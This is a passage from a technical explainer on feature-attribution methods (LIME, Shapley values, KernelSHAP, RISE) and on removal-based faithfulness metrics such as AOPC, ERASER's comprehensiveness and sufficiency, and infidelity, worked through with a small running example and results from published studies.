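Here f(z) is the model's output for the masked input, D is the distance between the masked and original inputs, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients a1 to ad are the scores. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of features and fit coefficients only for those.

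If all eight masks in the running example have equal weight, each coefficient is the mean output with the feature present minus the mean output with it masked:

a1 = (1.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1)/4 − (1.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5

a3 = (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5)/4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5

By symmetry, a2 is also 0.5. The mean output over the eight masks is 1 and each feature is present in half of them, so the intercept is 1 − 3·(0.5·0.5) = 0.25. The surrogate therefore predicts 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 for the full input, but the true output is 1.5.

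Giving more weight to masks near the original input changes the scores. If D² is the number of masked features, x1 and x2 each score r/(1 + r), where r = exp(−1/σ²), while x3 still scores 0.5. x1 and x2 each score 0.27 with σ = 1 and 0.02 with σ = 0.5, which is close to the occlusion result. The user chooses σ, and nothing in the model determines the right value.

LIME's scores are therefore coefficients of the linear surrogate, not of the network, and their meaning depends on which version of LIME produced them. With masks, a coefficient is the change in the surrogate's output when a feature goes from masked to present, so for a linear model it equals the feature's contribution. For tables of numbers, LIME can instead add noise to the values and fit the surrogate to the noisy values, which makes each coefficient a slope. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*,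 notes that this slope is measured per standard deviation of the feature. By default, however, the software sorts each numerical feature into four ranges and fits the surrogate to range membership.

The surrogate may also fit badly. In the running example, the equal-weight fit is off by 0.25 at every mask and reproduces 75% of the variation in the outputs. When Patel used the slope version to explain 120 predictions of a random forest trained on census data, the median surrogate reproduced only about 55% of the variation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting this fit with the explanation. Even a surrogate that fits well cannot show the effect of something the masks never change. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which hiding superpixels cannot explain.

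### Shapley values

Shapley values consider every possible set of present features. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present. The score of feature i is

a_i = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!]·(v(S with i added) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

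With three features, this factor is 1/3 when S contains no features or two features, and 1/6 when it contains one. For x1, the sets are the empty set, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}:

a1 = 1/3·(1 − 0) + 1/6·(1 − 1) + 1/6·(1.5 − 0.5) + 1/3·(1.5 − 1.5) = 0.5

The result for x2 is the same by symmetry. Adding x3 always raises the output by 0.5, so a3 is 0.5 and the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

Shapley values and occlusion can give the same feature opposite signs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe a sickness score that is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5, so occlusion gives each symptom −3. The Shapley value averages the +5 a symptom adds when it comes first and the −3 it adds when it comes second, which gives +1. Lundberg and Lee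 asked people to divide the credit in this case and one other, and the participants' answers were much closer to Shapley values than to LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the plausibility of Shapley values but not their faithfulness, since the −3 describes the model equally accurately.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" argues for Shapley values mainly through a uniqueness proof. Among methods whose scores add up to the model's output, only Shapley values give masked features no credit and satisfy a condition called consistency. Under this condition, a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. The proof determines how to divide the credit once each set of features S has a value v(S), but not how to choose those values.

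### What "absent" means

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so v(S) depends on what stands in for the absent ones. The calculation above used a single reference input. Two common alternatives use data instead, and they lead to the interventional and conditional Shapley values mentioned earlier:

- The marginal value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features that are present, and averages the outputs.
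- The conditional value function averages the output over cases in which the present features have their actual values, so the absent features take values that normally occur with them.

Written as formulas, with X a random example from the data and "rest" the features outside S, these are

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. We can see why if we add a fourth feature, x4, to the running example. The function ignores x4, but x4 equals x3 in every training example. Both features are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, independently of x1 and x2. The term 0.5·x3 is 0.5 at the input and 0.25 on average, so there is 0.25 to divide between x3 and x4.

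Under the marginal function, changing x4 never affects the output, so x3 scores 0.25 and x4 scores 0. Under the conditional function, knowing that x4 is 1 also tells us that x3 is 1. Whichever is added first raises the expected output by 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.125.

The marginal version gives no credit to a feature the model ignores, but it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as one with x3 = 1 and x4 = 0. The conditional version avoids those inputs but gives credit to x4, even though the model ignores it. If the aim is faithfulness to the model, the marginal scores are easier to defend, provided the model's behaviour on impossible inputs is meaningful.

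Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional function, then assume independent features to make the calculation practical, which reduces the conditional function to the marginal one. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) extends their estimation method to the conditional function. This requires estimating the dependence between features, which introduces another source of error.

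### KernelSHAP

Exact Shapley values require v for all 2^d sets, or about a million for 20 features. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 features for most problems. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of masks. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear surrogate, but a mask that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, k)·k·(d − k))

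where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to be exactly right for the reference and the full input. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and all possible masks, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

The table compares KernelSHAP with the equal-weight fit in the running example. Both have coefficients of 0.5, but KernelSHAP's intercept is 0 instead of 0.25.

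| Features present | Model output | Equal-weight fit | KernelSHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| x2, x3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| x1, x3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| x1, x2 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| x1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The coefficients agree because no more than two features interact in this function. If the output were 1 only when all three features were present, equal weights would give each feature a coefficient of 0.25, while its Shapley value would be 1/3. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values either. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that using LIME's weights instead of weights that do produce Shapley values significantly changes how credit for non-linear effects is divided.

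The marginal value function multiplies the number of model evaluations, because it averages the model's output for each mask over several background examples. In Patel's experiment, KernelSHAP used 1,500 masks and 40 background examples, so explaining one prediction with 12 features required evaluating 60,000 inputs.

### RISE

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for images, involves no regression. It draws a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. A pixel's score is the average output over N masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

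a_i = (1 / (N·E[M_i]))·Σ f(x ⊙ M)·M_i

Here M_i is the visibility of pixel i, E[M_i] is its average and ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They chose coarse masks partly because masking pixels independently can change a network's output erratically.

If the masks contain only zeros and ones, a pixel's RISE score is the mean output when that pixel is present, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. In the running example, using all eight masks gives scores of (1.25, 1.25, 1.25). A feature that the function ignored would score 1, the mean output over all masks, rather than 0. RISE scores are therefore useful for ranking features, but their size does not measure a feature's contribution.

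This offset matters in tests that use the size of the scores. Danese and colleagues arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the correct photograph. The share was 28% for RISE, 85% for KernelSHAP and 25% for a random map. Yet RISE had the best insertion AUC on ordinary photographs among the perturbation-based methods they tested. The offset probably explains much of RISE's poor result on the grid, because it gives even irrelevant pixels a positive score.

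### Sampling error and instability

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE all draw random masks, so running them twice on the same input gives different scores. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that KernelSHAP's error is almost entirely random variation rather than bias. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of masks, so halving the typical error takes four times as many masks. They recommend estimating this variation during the run and stopping when the largest standard deviation of any feature's score is, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

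An improvement that needs less computation is to pair each mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the first mask removes. In Covert and Lee's tests on four datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. They prove that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for complementary masks. When no more than two features interact, each difference equals the sum of the Shapley values on one side minus the sum on the other. In the running example, three pairs are enough:

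a1 + a2 + a3 = 1.5 − 0 = 1.5

a2 + a3 − a1 = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5

a1 + a3 − a2 = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5

Solving these equations gives 0.5 for every feature from six model calls instead of eight.

More complicated interactions still cause errors. *PolySHAP* (2026) reduces these errors by adding interaction terms to the regression, but the number of possible terms grows quickly. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP fits only the terms that can affect Shapley values and uses decision trees to find the important ones. On a crime dataset with 101 features and about 11,000 model calls, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, and 2.7 for averaging over random orderings. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight datasets, coming first on four and second on four.

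Patel measured instability by rerunning LIME and KernelSHAP on unchanged inputs. The typical change in the score for age was 0.44% of the total attribution for LIME and 0.09% for KernelSHAP. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and the top three features usually stayed the same. These changes are small, but the setting was easy, with only 12 features and thousands of samples. The comparison also favours KernelSHAP, which evaluated 12 times as many inputs as LIME.

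*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports that LIME and SHAP had much lower average robustness scores than DeepLIFT on the same neural network. DeepLIFT has an advantage because it uses no random masks. More sampling can remove the random variation in LIME and SHAP, but it cannot correct a poor choice of neighbourhood or value function.

### Models that behave differently on masked inputs

Masked inputs often look unlike real data, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with classifiers that based their decisions entirely on race or gender. They trained a second model to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate. The combined system used the discriminatory classifier for records that the second model labeled as real and a harmless classifier for the rest.

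LIME then ranked a harmless feature first for nearly all the test cases, and the attack fooled SHAP in most of them. SHAP was harder to fool because its scores must account for the whole output, which tends to spread credit over several features. On real records, the systems built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the discriminatory classifier, while those built to fool SHAP did so only 75% to 91% of the time. The attacker must know roughly how the auditor will alter the records, and systems designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

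Many of the proposed defences make the altered records more realistic. Neighborhood SHAP draws replacement values from similar records, and CLIME lets experts specify which combinations are possible. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes methods that use data generators or knockoffs, which are synthetic features that imitate the correlations in real data. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) instead compare the model's decision on each altered record with the labels of the most similar real records, and treat disagreement as a sign of deception. In their tests, this detected the attack and exposed the hidden features.

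These defences have drawbacks. Carmichael and Scheirer note that CLIME needs hand-written constraints and discrete data, and that it is unclear how Neighborhood SHAP affects the quality of explanations. Their own method requires the auditor to have a representative set of real records. More realistic replacements also bring the scores closer to those from the conditional value function, which can assign importance to features the model ignores.

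The problem can arise even with an honest developer, because masked inputs are off-distribution for ordinary networks too. These networks' attribution scores may therefore also reflect behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

### Why these methods can do well on removal tests

Perturbation-based methods have an advantage on removal tests because they compute their scores from the same kind of intervention. Occlusion's top-ranked patch is the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other ranking can lower the output more at the first step of a deletion test that uses the same patches and masking operator. Similarly, RISE scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible, and the insertion test measures the output as top-ranked pixels become visible.

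Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE and the deletion and insertion scores in the same paper, and RISE did best on both. On ResNet-50, its insertion AUC was 0.727, against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, which uses no masks. These results are good evidence that RISE predicts how a network responds to masking, but weaker evidence about what the network relies on for intact photographs, because any error that masking introduces affects both the method and the test. In Slack and colleagues' system, a removal test with similar replacement values would mostly query the harmless classifier, so it could confirm the false explanation.

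The advantage also depends on how closely the method's masks match those used in the test. Danese and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, removing or restoring 1% of the pixels at a time. Their controls were a random map and a map that always highlights the centre of the image.

| Map | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
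| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.107 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.111 | 0.635 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.117 | 0.557 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.115 | 0.675 |

All four methods beat both controls on insertion, but on VGG-16 all four did worse than random on deletion. This is probably because the random map removes pixels scattered over the whole image, which disrupts it faster than removing one region at a time. The centre map scores well on insertion without using the network, partly because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and because the map restores a compact, recognizable region. Much of the methods' lead over the random map on insertion may therefore come from the shape of the regions they highlight.

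## Scoring attributions by removing features

Removal tests such as deletion and insertion follow much the same procedure but differ in what they remove at each step and in how they reduce the results to a single number. These choices can change which attribution scores best.

### The procedure

1. Sort the features of the input x from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Run the network on x and record its output f(x) for the class it predicts.
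3. Replace the next feature or group of features in the ranking, run the network again and record its output for the same class.
4. Repeat step 3 until L steps are complete.
5. Reduce the recorded outputs to one number and average it over many inputs.
6. Put a random ranking through the same steps as a control.

Bach and colleagues used an early version on black-and-white images, flipping one pixel at a time to the opposite colour, so researchers often call the test pixel flipping. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs by replacing small regions. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in output. If x(k) is the input after k steps, then

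AOPC = (1/(L + 1))·Σ (f(x) − f(x(k))), summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

The term for k = 0 is always 0, because x(0) is the intact input. A higher AOPC is better.

Deletion AUC is the area under the same curve instead of over it. For a single input, the two scores therefore rank attributions in the same order if both tests remove all features in equal steps and use the same replacement. For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy of the photograph because sharp-edged patches on a blank background can mislead a network, which might, for example, mistake an oval patch for a balloon.

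The running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3, shows how these scores behave. The input is (1, 1, 1), and a removed feature takes the value 0.

| Ranking | Outputs during removal | AOPC (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
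| x1, x3, x2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.083 | 1.083 |

The top two rankings put x3 at opposite ends, but all three scores are the same for both. Removing x3 first lowers the output by 0.5. Removing x1 first leaves the output unchanged, but removing x2 next lowers it by 1, which makes up for the delay. The tie is exact only because x3 has a coefficient of 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.6, the ranking that starts with x3 would have the higher AOPC, and with 0.4 it would have the lower one. Stopping after one removal would also break the tie in favour of the ranking that starts with x3.

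The ranking x1, x3, x2 has the worst deletion score and the best insertion score. Restoring x1 and then x3 brings back the full output in two steps, but removing them in that order leaves x2, which keeps the output high. When both tests use the same replacement, the insertion AUC of a ranking equals the deletion AUC of the reverse ranking. Insertion therefore measures how little the network's output depends on the features at the bottom of the ranking.

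All three scores depend only on the order of the features. The attribution (0, 0, 1.5), which one version of relevance propagation gave for this function, gives x3 three times its actual effect but scores the same as (0, 0, 0.5). An attribution of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) ties all three features, so its AOPC could be 0.625 or 0.5 depending on how the software breaks ties.

### The first comparison on photographs

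Samek and colleagues introduced AOPC when they compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images each from SUN397, MIT Places and ImageNet. The first two collections contain scenes, and ImageNet contains mostly objects. One network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes, and another classified the ImageNet images.

One experiment replaced 9-by-9-pixel regions of each image with random pixel values, starting with the most relevant region. The 100 replacement steps covered 15.7% of the image, and the process was repeated 10 times to reduce the effect of randomness in the replacements.

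LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat random order. This method, from Zeiler and Fergus, passes signals backwards through the network and discards the negative ones at each ReLU. Sensitivity, which scores a pixel by the size of its gradient, came last.

On SUN397, sensitivity did worse than random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the SUN397 images and the network's training images. The gradient describes how the output varies near an image, and the network had learned little about inputs near the SUN397 images. On MIT Places, the same network's gradients beat random order, at least in the early steps. Ignoring the gradient's sign may also have hurt sensitivity, because removing evidence against the class raises the output.

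All five authors had helped invent LRP. They argue that the test does not depend on relevance conservation and so gives LRP no artificial advantage, and they kept the settings from the original LRP paper instead of tuning them. These safeguards are reasonable, but the comparison omits occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had already published. The random replacements are also large changes, whereas gradients are meant to describe small ones. The results are good evidence that LRP ranked regions better than two older methods under this kind of replacement.

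The methods beat random order by much less on the two scene collections than on ImageNet, probably because almost every part of a cluttered scene contains some evidence for its class.

A random ranking also beat Grad-CAM, a widely used method, on ordinary ImageNet photographs when Wang and Wang (2022) ran pixel flipping on VGG-16 in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. Flipping pixels in random order reduced both accuracy and the predicted scores faster than following Grad-CAM's ranking. They argue that this does not make random scores a better explanation, and that a metric is fair only to methods that share its goal. The more likely cause of Grad-CAM's result is that random order damages the whole image at once, as in Danese and colleagues' deletion tests on VGG-16.

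### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that the opening section applied to the running example. If R is the set of words that an explanation selects and f is the probability of the predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Sufficiency is negative if the selected words alone make the network more confident than the full text does.

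An attribution scores every word, so evaluators have to decide how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues either select the average number of words that people highlighted in the same dataset, or compute the measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also call this average AOPC.

Two related measures work on tables of numbers. As Shanklin and colleagues describe them, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the absolute change in output, whether a rise or a fall, when random noise is added to the top-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the change when noise is added to the remaining features instead; for PGU, a smaller change is better.

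DeYoung and colleagues tested three attribution methods on seven text datasets, with a random ranking as a control. The table shows the averaged measures for two of the datasets. In the film-review data, the network decides whether a review is positive. In e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Ranking | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
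|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on each measure in six of the seven datasets. As a perturbation-based method, it has the advantage on removal tests noted earlier. Attention weights matched the words that people had highlighted better than the other methods did in five datasets, so a benchmark that relied on human highlights would have favoured attention. But attention weights had lower comprehensiveness than gradients in all seven datasets, and their sufficiency on e-SNLI was worse than random.

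### Testing the size of the scores

Rankings discard the size of the scores, so other tests compare the scores with the changes in output that they are supposed to predict. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure this with a correlation. They choose many random sets S, all containing the same number of features, and set the features in each S to a reference value. Faithfulness correlation is

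corr(sum of a_i over S, f(x) − f(x with S at the reference))

A correlation of 1 means that the drop in output increases linearly with the total score of the removed features. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the correlation. The correlation therefore measures whether the relative differences between scores are correct, not their absolute values.

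The correlation can change sign with the size of the sets removed. In the running example, removing x1, x2 or x3 alone lowers the output by 0, 0 or 0.5 respectively, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.5) has a correlation of 1. With sets of two, removing x1 and x2 lowers the output by 1, although their scores add up to 0. Removing x3 with either other feature lowers it by 0.5, and their scores add up to 0.5. The correlation for the same attribution is therefore −1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the correlation is undefined at both sizes because all sets of the same size have the same total score.

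Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Let I be a random vector that says how much to subtract from each feature. The infidelity of an attribution a is

INFD(a) = E[(I·a − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I·a is the change that the attribution predicts and the other term is the actual change. Lower is better. The scores multiply changes in the features, so they act as coefficients. To test a method that returns contributions, one first has to divide each score by the feature's distance from the reference. In the running example this distance is 1, so the division makes no difference.

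### Infidelity as a regression

Finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the output changes as the data and the perturbations as the predictors. Write Δ for f(x) − f(x − I). Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives

E[I·Iᵀ]·a = E[I·Δ], so a* = E[I·Iᵀ]⁻¹·E[I·Δ]

provided that the matrix E[I·Iᵀ] has an inverse. Yeh and colleagues write the answer with Integrated Gradients in place of Δ and describe it as a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. But the gradients enter only through their product with I, which by completeness is exactly Δ. The formula therefore needs only the network's outputs.

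Suppose the perturbations in the running example remove each of the seven non-empty sets of features equally often. Each feature is in four of these sets, each pair of features is in two, and the output drops over the sets that contain a given feature add up to 3. The regression equations are

4a1 + 2a2 + 2a3 = 3

2a1 + 4a2 + 2a3 = 3

2a1 + 2a2 + 4a3 = 3

and their solution is 0.375 for every feature. The table compares this attribution with three others.

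| Attribution | Infidelity, single features removed | Infidelity, all seven sets removed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5), from the gradient or occlusion | 0 | 0.286 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), from Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| (0.375, 0.375, 0.375), the optimum for seven sets | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| (0, 0, 0), no attribution | 0.083 | 0.571 |

The attribution (0, 0, 0.5) scores perfectly when the test removes single features, but (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores better when the test removes each of the seven sets, so their ranking depends on the choice of perturbations. When the test removes only single features, even an all-zero attribution scores better than the Shapley values, so it is a useful control for infidelity.

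The optimum for seven sets also explains x3 poorly, giving it a score of 0.375 although it always adds 0.5 to the output. The regression has no intercept, so it adjusts x3's score to compensate for the interaction between x1 and x2, which a linear formula cannot fit. The equal-weight LIME fit in the previous section used the same outputs with an intercept and gave x3 the correct score of 0.5.

With different perturbations, other familiar methods minimize infidelity. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single features. If the perturbations set one feature at a time to zero, multiplying the optimal scores by the input gives occlusion. If they are weighted as in KernelSHAP, the same multiplication gives Shapley values. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with the reference, any attribution that satisfies completeness has an infidelity of 0,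 including (1.5, 0, 0) in the running example.

A standard property of least squares shows what the metric measures in general:

INFD(a) = INFD(a*) + (a − a*)ᵀ·E[I·Iᵀ]·(a − a*)

The first term is the same for every attribution, so infidelity ranks attributions by how close they are to the regression's solution. Infidelity is a fair test of faithfulness only if that solution is a good explanation.

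Yeh and colleagues removed random squares from images and compared existing methods with the attribution that is optimal for this perturbation. On CIFAR-10 images, the optimal attribution necessarily had the lowest infidelity, at 2.27, compared with 5.78 for KernelSHAP and about 16 for both the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients. The two gradient methods may have scored nearly the same because both predicted almost none of the change in output, but the comparison had no all-zero attribution that could confirm this.

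They also found that SmoothGrad's averaging lowered the infidelity of plain gradients on handwritten digits from 4.12 to 1.84. This is better evidence for SmoothGrad than its cleaner pictures, because infidelity compares the attribution scores with the network's outputs.

Yeh and colleagues trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption beside it. In a small study, 16 people used heatmaps to guess which half of the input a network relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the infidelity-optimal heatmap and 47% to 53% of the time with gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The perturbation for the optimal heatmap removed exactly the left or right half, so the two areas to compare were built into the method.

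### Why raw scores are not comparable across models

Samek and colleagues computed AOPC at several stages of a network's training on CIFAR-10 and found that it rose as the network's performance improved. They suggested that heatmap quality could be used to judge a network. But AOPC can rise because the network has changed, even if the attributions are no more faithful.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate the problem with two linear models:

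f1(x) = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4

f2(x) = 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

Both f1 and f2 output 1 when every feature is 1, and the correct contributions are the coefficients. Removing the features in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for f1 and 0.90 for f2. (Edin and colleagues leave out the k = 0 term and divide by L, so their values are higher than Samek and colleagues' formula would give.) The attributions are equally faithful, but f2 relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner.

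Interactions can have an even larger effect. For a model that outputs 0.7 if x1 or x2 is on, plus 0.3 if x3 or x4 is on, the best possible ranking has an AOPC of 0.6. If the model instead requires both features in each pair, even the worst ranking scores 0.65, higher than the best ranking for the first model.

Edin and colleagues' solution is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for the same model and input, and rescale:

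Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Their displayed formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but their algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest. An exact search over all orders of the features is practical only for very short texts. For longer texts, they use beam search, which builds rankings one feature at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. With five rankings kept, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512 tokens on a powerful graphics processor.

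One study tested eight attribution methods and twelve language models on sentiment, news and sentence-pair data. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but mediocre for the second.

Normalizing the scores often changed which models looked most faithful. The table shows the rank correlation between raw and normalized results, where 1 means the order did not change. Here, sufficiency means the AOPC from removing the lowest-ranked words first.

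| Data | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the ranking of methods within a model much less. For a single input it cannot change the ranking, because it rescales every method's score in the same way. The ranking by average score can change slightly because inputs with a narrow range of possible scores now count for more. Raw AOPC scores are therefore fairly safe for comparing methods on a single network, as Samek and colleagues did. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared raw scores across models, and the conclusions from those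 comparisons need rechecking.

Some differences between models remained. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, an attribution method for transformers, had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the simplifying assumptions of attribution methods fit the RoBERTa model less well, but they did not test this.

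Normalized scores still need a random control. In the running example, the rankings x3, x1, x2 and x1, x2, x3 both get a perfect 1, while x1, x3, x2 gets 0. Four of the six possible rankings are perfect, so a random ranking would average 0.67. Normalized scores can also be wrong if the search is too small to find the correct limits. For AG News, the search had to keep 1,000 rankings at each step before the limits stabilized.

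### The effect of starting confidence

Comparing scores between groups of inputs can also be misleading, even when the network is the same. A deletion curve starts at the network's output for the intact input, so a weak prediction has less area under its curve even if the attribution is no better. AOPC has the opposite bias, because an output that starts low can't fall as far.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) measured this effect in a network that finds pedestrians in video from moving cars. The study used D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, to explain 300 detections from each of two datasets, PIE and JAAD. Detection strength combines the network's confidence with how closely its box matches the original one. The rank correlation between deletion AUC and detection strength before any deletion was 0.70 on PIE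 and 0.82 on JAAD.

The table splits the detections into thirds by the network's confidence. Its last column is a rough correction that divides the published average AUC by the published average starting strength.

| Dataset and confidence | Starting strength | Deletion AUC | AUC divided by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
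| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

On JAAD, the deletion AUC is four times as high for confident detections as for weak ones, but most of that difference disappears after dividing by the starting strength. Without this correction, explanations would appear least faithful when the network is most confident. The effect is not specific to D-RISE, since the correlation was 0.74 for EigenCAM, which computes its heatmap from the network's internal activations without masking anything.

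Dividing each detection's AUC by its starting strength is unreliable when that strength is close to zero, so Florez-Zela compared the two datasets only among detections of similar strength. For strengths between 0.2 and 0.8, the AUC for D-RISE was still 0.034 to 0.048 higher on PIE than on JAAD, and these differences were statistically significant. For very weak and very strong detections, the differences were small and not significant. Starting strength therefore explains much but not all of the variation in deletion scores. The remaining gap could mean that D-RISE is less faithful on PIE, or it could reflect differences in pedestrian size or in how much of each pedestrian is hidden.

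## What to put in place of a removed feature

A removal test must replace each removed feature with some value, and the choice of value can determine which attribution scores best. In the running example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), removed features have so far been set to 0. If each feature is 0 or 1 equally often in the data and the masking operator uses the mean instead, removed features are set to 0.5. Setting both x1 and x2 to 0.5 makes their sum 1, which keeps the max term at 0, so removing both no longer lowers the output. The table gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC, higher is better) for three rankings.

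| Ranking | Removed features set to 0 | Removed features set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.625 | 0.063 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The first two rankings tie when removed features are replaced with zeros. If the mean is used instead, the first ranking scores three times as high as the second, and the ranking that was worst moves to the middle.

### How masking spoils a test

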